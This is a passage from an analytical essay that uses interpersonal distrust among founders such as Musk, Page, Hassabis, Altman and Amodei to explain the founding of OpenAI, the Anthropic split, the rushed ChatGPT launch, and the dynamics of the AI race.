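| Winner's advantage | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

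If *C* is 1.2 and *W* is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. If *W* falls to 0.7, each would prefer to pause if the other does. So in this model a moderate fall in hostility can make pausing worthwhile for both sides, even though they still disagree about who should win. A greater fear of losing control would have the same effect. Roussel and colleagues think this fear has been growing, and cite opinion polls, public statements by researchers and the creation of government safety institutes.

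When the states are unequal, the stronger one may prefer to pause while the weaker one races for a chance to overtake it. Less hostility between the states' leaders would not necessarily prevent this, because *W* also includes the military advantage of winning the race.

Roussel and colleagues wrote about states, and companies may not behave the same way. A company that pauses may run out of money, and its founder may expect to suffer little of the harm if something goes wrong. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, though anyone can check the paper's mathematics. The model also has only one round, so neither side can respond to what the other does.

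That last simplification matters most when *C* is between the two thresholds. There are then two stable outcomes, one where both states race and one where both pause, and each state prefers that both pause. But each will pause only if it expects the other to, so they need some way of convincing each other. A leader who thinks every sign of his rival's restraint is a trick will race, which gives the rival a good reason to race too.

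## Did fear of Hassabis and Page bring OpenAI into being?

Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of Page. In Fortune's slightly different account, Google's purchase of DeepMind scared Musk so much that he decided to start a rival company with Altman. If either account is right, personal fear led to the founding of the race's second leading lab, which would probably be the largest effect of hostility between founders so far.

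The argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI needed Musk's money and name to get started.
2. Musk provided them because he feared particular people, mainly Page and Hassabis.
3. Without OpenAI, no comparable lab would have appeared as soon.
4. OpenAI made other labs go faster.

If only the second premise is false, Musk still sped up the race, but for reasons that would have applied whoever ran Google.

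### The attempt to buy DeepMind

Hassabis helped to make Musk afraid of AI. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory after the two met at a conference in 2012. Musk said he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness could survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor it.

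A few weeks later Musk told Page about DeepMind. According to Mallaby's history, Musk bragged about his investment in the company, which may have helped to interest Google in buying it.

At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google was about to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise enough money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they talked to Hassabis on Skype for an hour from an upstairs closet. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Business Insider puts the price at $500 million and reports that Musk's offer never reached DeepMind's board.

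Hassabis had reasons to prefer Google that were unrelated to Musk's character. He wanted computing power, and Google could credibly promise it. Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, had stopped putting in more money by late 2012, and without him Musk might not have been able to raise the money. Facebook made a higher offer than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

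On the Skype call, Musk warned Hassabis about Page. If Musk had become an owner of DeepMind in Google's place, Hassabis would presumably have gone on running it. So in 2013 Musk was willing to leave Hassabis in charge of the lab but didn't want Page to own it. Musk expressed his fear of Page before he lost DeepMind, so resentment at the loss can't have caused it. That resentment might explain his hostility to Hassabis, which seems to have begun afterwards.

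### The founding and the billion-dollar pledge

After losing DeepMind and before founding a lab, Musk held dinners to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer. In May 2015 he also met President Obama and suggested regulation. Musk told Isaacson that Obama understood the problem but was not going to do anything about it.

The same month, Altman sent Musk the earliest surviving proposal for what became OpenAI. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. He thought the project could attract many of the top 50 researchers. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". By late June Altman had planned a first team of seven to ten people and found them a spare building in Mountain View.

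Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes Musk's testimony about OpenAI: "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people". He may have suggested a lab over dinner before Altman wrote to him, but in their emails Altman proposes the lab and Musk agrees. Altman's messages from that spring show no interest in Hassabis, though only a few of them are public.

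The dates don't fit Musk's story about the insult very well either. The New York Times history puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, but he had already written "Agree on all" to Altman's plan on 24 June. If the quarrel happened in 2013, as Isaacson thinks, Musk waited two years before he agreed to start a lab. Repeated arguments with Page may well have influenced him, but a single insult is unlikely to have been the whole reason.

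Altman might well have given up on OpenAI without Musk, since he nearly gave up even with Musk's backing. In June he asked Musk to be involved beyond sitting on the governing board, and added that even public support would help with recruiting. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that it seemed hopeless.

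Musk's money was easier to replace than his encouragement. When the founders announced the $1 billion pledge, they wrote that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk gave $38 million, by AP's figure, which was less than 4 percent of the pledge. Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues wrote in 2024 that other donors had given more than $90 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2016 was about $13 million, an amount that some of its other backers could have given alone. Hoffman, for example, was rich enough to pledge $1 billion towards DeepMind's independence.

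OpenAI's lawyers used the gap between Musk's pledge and his payments against him. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as visibly irritated when they asked whether he had backed off. Euronews reports that he withheld funding during the 2017 negotiations, and quotes Altman's testimony that Musk "had abandoned us". But Musk kept giving after he left the board in 2018, and The News dates his last contribution to four years before he sued in 2024.

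Musk's promise to cover any shortfall still helped to recruit scientists. Fortune (2023) puts Sutskever's salary at OpenAI at $1.9 million, about a third of what Google had offered him. A lab without rich backers couldn't have paid even that. So the first premise is probably true in a weaker form. Without Musk, Altman might have started a smaller lab, or started later, and he could easily have lost Sutskever.

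The second premise is harder to settle, because Musk also gave an impersonal reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent, with nothing to counterbalance it. He and Altman also wanted an alternative to Facebook. He told Isaacson they had in mind something like Linux, the free operating system, "not controlled by any one person or corporation". This suggests he would have opposed any company in Google's position.

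But Google's position would have alarmed Musk less if he had trusted Page. Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. A company with most of the world's AI talent is much more frightening if its head says that, so by the substitution test, part of Musk's fear was about Page himself. Hassabis seems to have mattered less than Page in 2015, although Brockman remembered Musk asking about Hassabis at an early dinner.

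### Computing power and capital, 2017 to 2019

OpenAI's search for a for-profit structure had much less to do with anyone's character. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that large computing clusters helped but mattered less than ideas from top people. He changed his mind the following year for a technical reason.

Sutskever explained why OpenAI needed more computing power in a June 2017 update, which OpenAI published. Researchers had once used big clusters mainly to run many experiments at the same time. That was a modest advantage, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, making it a hundred times larger without making it much slower. Sutskever thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest cluster that could compete had become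 10 to 100 times larger, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within one or two months.

In July he turned this into a plan. He had noticed that breakthroughs in AI tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they were doing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. So hardware speed limits how large a breakthrough can be. He asked for 5,000 graphics processors in place of OpenAI's 600. They would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, together more than OpenAI's income in 2016. He expected spending to rise exponentially after that, though he thought AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware.

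This case for more money would have been just as strong whoever ran DeepMind, but it doesn't fully explain the hurry. Sutskever also expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year. If he was right, a lab could wait a year and run the same experiment for perhaps a tenth of the cost. Waiting is a disadvantage only if someone else may get there first. He did have competitors in mind, since he wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage" and hoped for exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. But he compared OpenAI's computers with Google's and didn't mention Hassabis.

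Musk accepted most of this. In July he told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at the start but might not be any longer, according to Brockman's summary for Zilis. In September Musk had his wealth manager register a company, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, as OpenAI's future for-profit form. The negotiations then broke down over who would control the for-profit.

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money. He needed the jury to believe this, but Zilis's notes from September 2017 support him. Brockman and Sutskever believed a serious effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, and either amount would have been a small part of $10 billion.

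The founders next considered an initial coin offering, in which a company sells digital tokens to the public. Some of OpenAI's safety staff worried about unintended effects, and on 31 January 2018 Musk refused to support the offering because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. By March Altman was designing an investment that capped returns at 50 times the original sum. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". In 2019 OpenAI set the cap at 100 times for its first investors, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion.

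These companies wanted the technology, whatever they thought of Hassabis. In June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models.

Karpathy made the structural case most clearly in a memo to Musk on 31 January 2018. He put DeepMind's running costs in 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computers, and guessed that they had since doubled. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $20 billion in profit in 2016, so even $500 million would have been only 2.5 percent of its profit. Karpathy also thought that the main algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that progress came mostly from computing power, data and infrastructure. A lab with a new idea would therefore lead only briefly, because a richer lab could read the paper and copy it.

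Brockman disagreed with Musk that evening about what OpenAI should do. He wanted to try to keep it a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". This suggests that the leaders cared about more than beating Hassabis, since Brockman was writing to Musk, who feared Hassabis most.

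But the same email contained a plan to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with custom chips and a massive data centre. Brockman also called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He probably meant what he wrote about safety, but he also wanted to build one of the largest AI labs in the world. A rival looking at OpenAI's hiring would have had trouble telling his attitude from Musk's.

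### Tesla and Musk's departure

After the negotiations failed, Musk proposed that OpenAI become part of Tesla. By OpenAI's account, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially. Karpathy, who worked for Tesla, explained in his memo how this might pay for itself. He compared Tesla to a rocket whose first stage, the Model 3 car and its onboard computer, already existed. OpenAI's researchers would help build the second stage, a fully self-driving car, in two or three years. Sales would then fund AI research on Google's scale.

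The need for capital was a good reason for OpenAI to seek a rich partner, but a weak reason to choose Tesla. Karpathy thought Apple and Amazon had incompatible cultures, and he didn't mention Microsoft, which invested the next year. Tesla wasn't rich at the time. Musk later said it came within about a month of bankruptcy while expanding Model 3 production between 2017 and 2019. Tesla also didn't have a fully self-driving car within three years, although its share price rose so much in 2020 that it could have paid for a large lab anyway.

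The main difference between Tesla and the other candidates was that Musk ran it. OpenAI's staff did not want to work there, and Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September 2017 that Tesla had a duty to maximize shareholder returns. So although the size of the budget Musk proposed had a structural cause, his choice of Tesla was largely personal.

Musk's dissatisfaction frightened OpenAI's leaders. Rivlin (2025) writes that Altman made a panicky call to Hoffman in 2018, saying that "Elon's not happy" and that OpenAI knew what it wanted to do but had no idea how. Musk announced his departure to the staff on 20 February. According to OpenAI's timeline, he encouraged them to pursue their own way of raising billions and told them he would work on advanced AI at Tesla.

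OpenAI recovered quickly. In April Zilis reported that its first investment round would be "probably largely Reid money", meaning Reid Hoffman's. Altman testified that morale improved, because Musk had demotivated some important researchers by ranking their accomplishments. Altman isn't a neutral judge, but OpenAI did have about 100 employees by March 2019, the number Brockman had planned for the end of 2018.

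This is good evidence that OpenAI no longer needed Musk in 2018. It is weaker evidence about whether it needed him in 2015, because by the time he left, OpenAI had a team, a reputation and the result in Dota, none of which Altman had when he first wrote to Musk.

### Was Musk's alarm convenient?

Musk tried to buy DeepMind in 2013, asked for control of OpenAI in 2017, proposed to absorb it into Tesla in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Each time, his solution to the danger of AI would have given him more power over the technology. Mallaby suggests that after Musk failed to buy DeepMind, he wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. On this reading, Musk wanted to lead AI development and became alarmed about whoever was in his way.

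Musk's 2026 testimony gives this some support. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. Asked why he hadn't made it a charity, he said "for profit companies can be socially beneficial". Gonzalez Rogers also found it "ironic" that he was building a company in a field he considered so dangerous.

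Some of the evidence about Musk's ambition is weaker than it looks. Wang reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI when he died. Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much and might pass it on to his children. In Axios' version of the testimony, Musk wanted control to pass to his children. An offhand answer would reveal much less about his ambition than a plan to keep control in his family, and both versions come from Altman.

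In 2015 Musk mostly acted like someone who was simply worried. He proposed regulation to Obama, which would not have put him in charge. In June he accepted Altman's plan for five people to govern the lab, which gave Musk no special powers. He did ask for control in 2017, but by then OpenAI had impressive results and was about to become a company worth owning. If he only began to want control in 2017, that can't explain why he helped to found OpenAI two years earlier. The attempt to buy DeepMind is the main evidence that he wanted control all along.

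The founders do not seem to have exaggerated their alarm about Google to recruit people or raise money, though it was useful for both. If they had, they would have put it in the documents they wrote to attract people. On 8 December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, but neither man's draft of the opening mentions Google, DeepMind, Page or Hassabis. Both drafts warn in general terms against concentrating the power of AI. Musk expressed his fear of DeepMind mostly in private, to people who had already joined.

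Musk may have been more biased about himself than about his rivals. Anyone who believes that AGI is dangerous and that they are unusually trustworthy will want to control it. Musk could have judged Page accurately and still been wrong to think himself a safe alternative.

### Would someone else have started a similar lab?

Google had other possible competitors in 2015 besides OpenAI. Facebook had opened an AI lab in 2013, and Sutskever estimated in 2017 that it had 15,000 to 20,000 graphics processors, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI. Chips were getting faster, and Google researchers published the design of the transformer in 2017, so anyone could use it. Even without OpenAI, somebody would probably soon have built large language models.

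History offers some support for this. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Once the necessary knowledge exists, several people often find the next step. But Ogburn and Thomas collected only cases that had happened more than once, so their list doesn't show how common such cases are, or how much later each discovery would have come without the first person to make it.

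Neither Google nor Facebook built GPT-3 first, though both had everything they needed to do it. OpenAI gathered people who were willing to bet most of a small lab's resources on making one kind of model bigger, and large companies found it harder to make that kind of bet. This is the best reason to believe the third premise. It also limits how much credit or blame Musk deserves, because his plans for OpenAI didn't centre on language models, and the lab built all the GPT models after he left the board.

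The effect of founding OpenAI depends heavily on how soon someone else would have started a similar lab. In the earlier example, each lab has a 10 percent chance per year of finding a missing idea, and two labs working from the start need a little over five years on average. If the second lab starts two years late, the average rises to about 6.2 years, so founding it on time saves only 11 months. If nobody ever starts a second lab, the average is 10 years, so founding it saves about 4.7 years. In this example, the founding matters about five times as much if nobody would have replaced OpenAI as it does if someone would have done so after two years.

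Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. His book includes the argument that competition between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop American labs from racing one another, though he may only be reporting what Hassabis thought. Critics reply that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. They suspect that founders use China to justify a competition they want for other reasons.

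The founders' emails support the critics on this point, at least for the early years. In the published correspondence, Musk first raised China as a reason to change course in July 2017, nineteen months after OpenAI's launch. Competition with China may have kept the race going later, but there is no sign that it caused OpenAI's founding.

Other critics go further and think that history depended on a few people. They argue that Musk and Page were friends who might have settled their disagreement if they had taken a little more care, and that DeepMind had no serious competition until they fell out. This probably exaggerates the importance of one friendship. Altman was not part of the quarrel, and he wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first. Other ambitious people would probably have challenged DeepMind before long once AGI began to look possible. Mallaby is most convincing that there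 would eventually have been a race, and the critics are most convincing about when it started and who was in it.

### Did OpenAI make the others faster?

In its first few years, OpenAI may have helped DeepMind more by sharing its research than by competing. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. Karpathy warned about this kind of help in his memo six months later. Such sharing would have sped up DeepMind even if the two labs had been on good terms.

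Google also supplied computing to OpenAI. In December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Google would probably not have rented computers to OpenAI if it had been determined to destroy the company, although its cloud division may simply have wanted the business.

One objection to the fourth premise is that DeepMind was already working as fast as it could and its leaders took little interest in OpenAI. But DeepMind could work hard on research while Google took its time over products, so a competitor could still speed up the products. OpenAI did this mostly after it released ChatGPT in 2022. In June 2026 Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a "race to the bottom", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He wasn't blaming OpenAI alone, and his own lab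 is part of that environment.

### Three alternative histories

If Musk and Page had never quarrelled, OpenAI would still have been founded unless Musk had refused to support it and Altman had found no other backer. Musk might still have supported it because he feared Google's size. Altman had already written his proposal and could have asked Hoffman or Thiel for money. A friendly Page might have given Musk a real role in overseeing DeepMind, which would have removed one of Musk's reasons for wanting a competitor. But Google would have had to take that oversight seriously, and it showed little interest in doing so.

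If Musk had bought DeepMind instead, he would have had to cover its running costs as well as the purchase price. By 2016, even excluding computers, the lab was spending as much in under two months as he gave OpenAI in total. Without Google's computers, Hassabis might have taken longer to build AlphaGo, so Musk's ownership could have slowed the race for a while. But Google would have kept its own researchers, including Sutskever, and would probably have built up Google Brain to compete. Musk and Hassabis would also have had to agree on who controlled the lab, and Musk and his co-founders could not agree on that at OpenAI.

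Finally, suppose that nobody had founded OpenAI. Musk's absence alone would not have caused a long delay. Sutskever would also have had to stay at Google without persuading it to invest in larger models. Amodei, who was working at Google Brain when OpenAI recruited him in 2016, would have had to stay too, or at least not start a lab of his own. Facebook would have had to remain uninterested. All of this could have lasted a year or two, but ten years is much less likely, because improving chips made it cheaper each year for anyone to try larger models.

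## The Anthropic split and the launch of ChatGPT

Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in mid-2016 and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In December 2020 he and six colleagues resigned, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. His quarrel with Altman is the best documented of those in which Musk was not a rival, so it can help us judge whether distrust of one person has affected the race more than once.

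Two journalists have reconstructed the split, mostly from people they don't name. Keach Hagey's account for The Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished, draws on current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails for a book. He published an article in The Atlantic in September 2026, which two Chinese reports summarize: 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 凤凰网's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public in 2026, so people on each side had a financial reason to make the other look bad.

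### Why Amodei left OpenAI

Some of the disputes were about policy. In 2017, when OpenAI needed money to replace Musk's, Brockman and Sutskever considered raising it from governments. Roose reports, based on five people's accounts, that they would have auctioned rights to OpenAI's future AGI. Hagey reports that they would have sold to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason. In December he wrote to his colleagues that the plan would intensify the arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project, but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

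Amodei would presumably have objected to this plan whoever proposed it. His later complaints were more about whether he could believe what Altman told him. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei said he would stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Altman agreed. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman himself if he did a bad job. In 2020, Amodei asked Altman which customers had permission to test GPT-3, and later found a longer list that Altman hadn't mentioned.

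Amodei and Altman quarrelled over Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. Amodei wanted the contract to guarantee that Microsoft could not stop OpenAI from keeping its Charter's promise to help a safer rival. According to 龙, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused, and Amodei believed that Altman had either given way or never asked, and then lied about it. According to 凤凰网, Altman agreed to raise the matter, but left the guarantee out of the contract and let Amodei think he had dealt with it. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

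Hagey also found ordinary grievances about power and credit. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, and was angry when Brockman and Altman went to meet Barack Obama without telling him. In early 2020 Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a manager at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Daniela called in the executive Altman had named as his source, who had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it.

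OpenAI's managers also had complaints about Amodei. A former colleague told Roose that he habitually presented his view as the safe or moral one, which made anyone who disagreed seem not to care about safety. Some managers suspected that he was using safety to gain power.

Dario Amodei's conditions for staying at OpenAI are better evidence of his motives than anything he or Altman has said since. According to Roose, he wanted his safety team to be able to stop product launches. According to Hagey, he also insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he couldn't work with Brockman. The veto was about policy, though it would have given his own team a lot of power. The other two conditions would have made little sense if he had objected only to OpenAI's policies. But his objections to the policies and to the people in charge are hard to separate completely. A research director who trusts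 his chief executive can lose an argument about policy and stay, because he expects the chief executive to keep his promises next time.

Amodei has stressed trust. The Decoder reports that he denied leaving over technical disagreements and said that working for someone "whose motivations are not sincere" won't work. Business Today (2026) reports that by June 2026 he said he was "completely at peace" with the two companies going their own ways, and expected the market and public opinion to decide between them.

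Like Musk, Amodei seems to have thought a rival lab was dangerous largely because of the man in charge. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a profile in The Information, reports that he had long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some of Anthropic's own staff joked that he had "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's online name. But Amodei had much better evidence about Altman than Musk had about Hassabis, since he had worked with Altman for more than four years and could point to particular incidents. Sutskever later distrusted Altman too. He had opposed Amodei in some of their quarrels at OpenAI, so his agreement is more informative than that of a friend who followed Amodei to Anthropic. The two men's experience bears on whether to rely on Altman's promises, but it doesn't show how he would use AGI.

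### What the split did to the race

In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind, so he evidently didn't share Musk's fear of Hassabis. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at OpenAI, suggested that he start a company instead. Amodei's distrust of Altman led to a new lab rather than strengthening DeepMind. He first imagined Anthropic as a research group of about 50 people, but it had thousands of employees by the end of 2025.

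Amodei's departure also left OpenAI with one fewer senior person who was likely to slow it down over safety concerns. According to the profile in The Information, his safety team worried before GPT-3's training began that the model might reach the level of AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. The worry turned out to be mistaken.

OpenAI lost several of its best researchers in the split, just as it was planning GPT-4. The group that left called it "the divorce". Under the terms the lawyers negotiated, Amodei had a few weeks to recruit OpenAI's staff, after which Anthropic could not approach them for a year. The split may at first have slowed OpenAI more than Anthropic sped anybody up, but that had changed by late 2022.

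### Two weeks in November 2022

The fullest account of OpenAI's decision to launch ChatGPT is a Reuters report of 11 June 2026, which The Star carried as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. At OpenAI, some employees were developing a "super-assistant", while the co-founder John Schulman was working on a chat interface. Managers had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

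In mid-November, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told his staff to build one quickly. One person Reuters interviewed summed up the new deadline as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Anthropic did have a working chatbot, as rumoured, and had held it back for months, but OpenAI's leaders wrongly concluded that Anthropic was preparing to launch it. This is the clearest reported case of a lab misreading a rival and changing a launch date because of it. The mistake was understandable, because Anthropic had not announced that it was holding Claude back, and most companies that build a product mean to sell it.

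The story relies on unnamed sources, including four cited by Reuters. Karen Hao (2025) and Mallaby give similar accounts, which makes it more credible, though all three may have talked to some of the same people. No published email or message contains Altman's order. Both companies declined to comment to Reuters on the rivalry between their chief executives.

In an earlier account, published in The New York Times in February 2023, Roose reported that some OpenAI executives had worried that rival companies, not Anthropic alone, might release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also hoped that users' reactions to an older model would help them improve the new one. Roose's sources were describing events less than three months old, before the feud with Anthropic became famous. People who told the story in 2026 knew how bitter the feud had become, and may have given Anthropic a larger part than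 it had at the time.

### How much time the rumour saved

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4 to release a chatbot, the rumour brought the release forward by about three and a half months. But March was only a date managers had considered. Schulman's interface might have come out before then, or the assistant might have been late.

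Suppose that without the rumour there was a 40 percent chance of a launch in mid-January, a 40 percent chance of one in March with GPT-4, and a 20 percent chance of one in mid-May. The expected saving is then

0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 3.1 months.

The probabilities are guesses, but any plausible ones give an answer of a few months for one product.

OpenAI had already trained the model behind ChatGPT and had finished training GPT-4 in August, so the rumour did not give it better models any sooner. Developers could already pay to use similar models, so launching early, on two weeks' notice, probably added less risk than it seems.

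ChatGPT's success attracted an enormous amount of money and talent to AI, which could have sped up later models. If any good chatbot would have set off the same boom, the boom also came about three months early. The effect could be larger only if the exact date mattered, for example because it let OpenAI become famous before Google or Anthropic released anything. Three months is a long time for labs that compete over weeks, but it is much less than the difference founding OpenAI might have made.

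### Was the grudge necessary?

Other companies launched chatbots in 2022 without causing any known panic at OpenAI. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August, and Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, opened its chatbot to the public in September. Apparently a rumour about Anthropic, rather than either of these releases, led Altman to set a two-week deadline.

This suggests that OpenAI saw Anthropic as a special case, but not necessarily for personal reasons. Meta's chatbot was poor and Character.AI's was mainly for entertainment, but Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3, so OpenAI's leaders had reason to expect good work from them. To isolate the effect of the grudge, we would have to know whether the same rumour about an equally talented lab run by strangers would have led to the same order.

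It probably would have led to an early launch. OpenAI had little to lose by rushing out a model that already existed, and it might have lost a lot by being second. As with Musk and DeepMind, even a small chance of being beaten was then enough to justify the launch, whether or not Altman disliked Amodei.

But a grudge may have made Altman react more strongly. Many of OpenAI's employees had seen the departures as a rebuke to him, according to Reuters, and losing to the people who had left would have been humiliating. The experiments on rivalry suggest that people care more about beating a rival than the practical stakes can explain. A grudge could therefore help explain why the deadline was two weeks rather than two months, even if the commercial motive was enough to explain an early launch. Nobody has published anything by Altman from that month that would let us check this.

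### Google's reaction

Google had shown its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021 but had not released it to the general public, partly because it feared that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. By 21 December 2022, The New York Times had reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Musk had wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Page, who, like Brin, had stepped back from running Google. In response to ChatGPT, Pichai asked both men to help review the company's AI plans.

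Google had withheld a chatbot for a year and a half before ChatGPT's launch. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and began letting the public use it on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. In April, it merged Google Brain and DeepMind.

Hassabis's tone changed as well. In an interview that Time published in January 2023, he urged AI developers not to move fast and break things. Five months after ChatGPT's launch, he told Mallaby that "this is wartime", and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". He didn't mention any individuals. Microsoft had just added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and search was Google's main source of income, so Google would have had to respond whoever was running OpenAI.

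Mallaby concludes that the incentives for a gradual release of AI collapsed once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. This was true even of Anthropic, which released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. That month, Anthropic explained that it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and what was publicly available had narrowed. OpenAI had hurried to release ChatGPT because it expected Anthropic to launch a chatbot, and doing so removed one of Anthropic's reasons for waiting.

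If personal hostility sped up this sequence, it did so mainly at the first step. After that, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had good commercial reasons for what they did.

### The two chief executives since 2025

The hostility between Altman and Amodei has since become public. In February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, with headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Treachery". Altman called the advertisements deceptive. At a summit in India that month, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had the technology executives on stage join hands, but Altman and Amodei touched elbows instead.

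DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* describes a later, more serious quarrel over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic wanted terms that would keep its AI out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon refused. Hours after the talks collapsed, Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei wrote to his staff that OpenAI's statements about the deal were "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are". Altman said he had been trying to calm things down, but admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

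Amodei attributed the deal to Altman's character and gave no weight to Altman's stated motive, as someone with an inherent bad faith model would. But this alone does not show that he has one, because OpenAI gained a contract from its supposed attempt at peacemaking, and a fair-minded rival might also have been suspicious. Some of Amodei's other remarks are harder to defend as reactions to evidence. Hagey reports that he compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. According to 龙, he called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal Slack, and a communications executive asked him to delete the message during the crisis at OpenAI in 2023. Some people at OpenAI in turn describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and hypocritical about safety. The two sides' views of each other are closer to a mirror image than Musk's and Hassabis's ever were.

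Reuters calls the tension between the two men the driving force of the AI boom, and says it affects how quickly their companies release products. In February, OpenAI and Anthropic released competing coding models less than an hour apart, according to Tech Brew (2026). Anthropic filed to go public on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Three people told Reuters that Altman had clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready in time. Altman said in a television interview that he didn't want to rush. 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and was worth about $1.27 trillion by the end of the day.

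Two ordinary competitors might have behaved in much the same way, since each company was copying what had worked for the other. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because OpenAI had done well with them. OpenAI put more people into its coding product after a new version of Claude Code did well in late 2025. The rush to go public first looks more like a personal contest, but there was also a financial reason for it, because the first company to list could influence how investors judged the second.

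OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to headlines that month on the news site that published 龙's article, the two companies jointly called for a slowdown with international coordination, and Microsoft also supported a slowdown, but President Trump took a different position.

Calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, and each company stands to gain if the other slows too, so the joint call did not require much trust. But it did mean taking the same side in public only months after the quarrels over advertising and the Pentagon. Altman and Amodei can evidently work together when they have a strong common interest, whatever they think of each other's characters. 凤凰网 reports that their companies cooperate on safety, although almost nobody expects a real reconciliation.

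### A six-week delay

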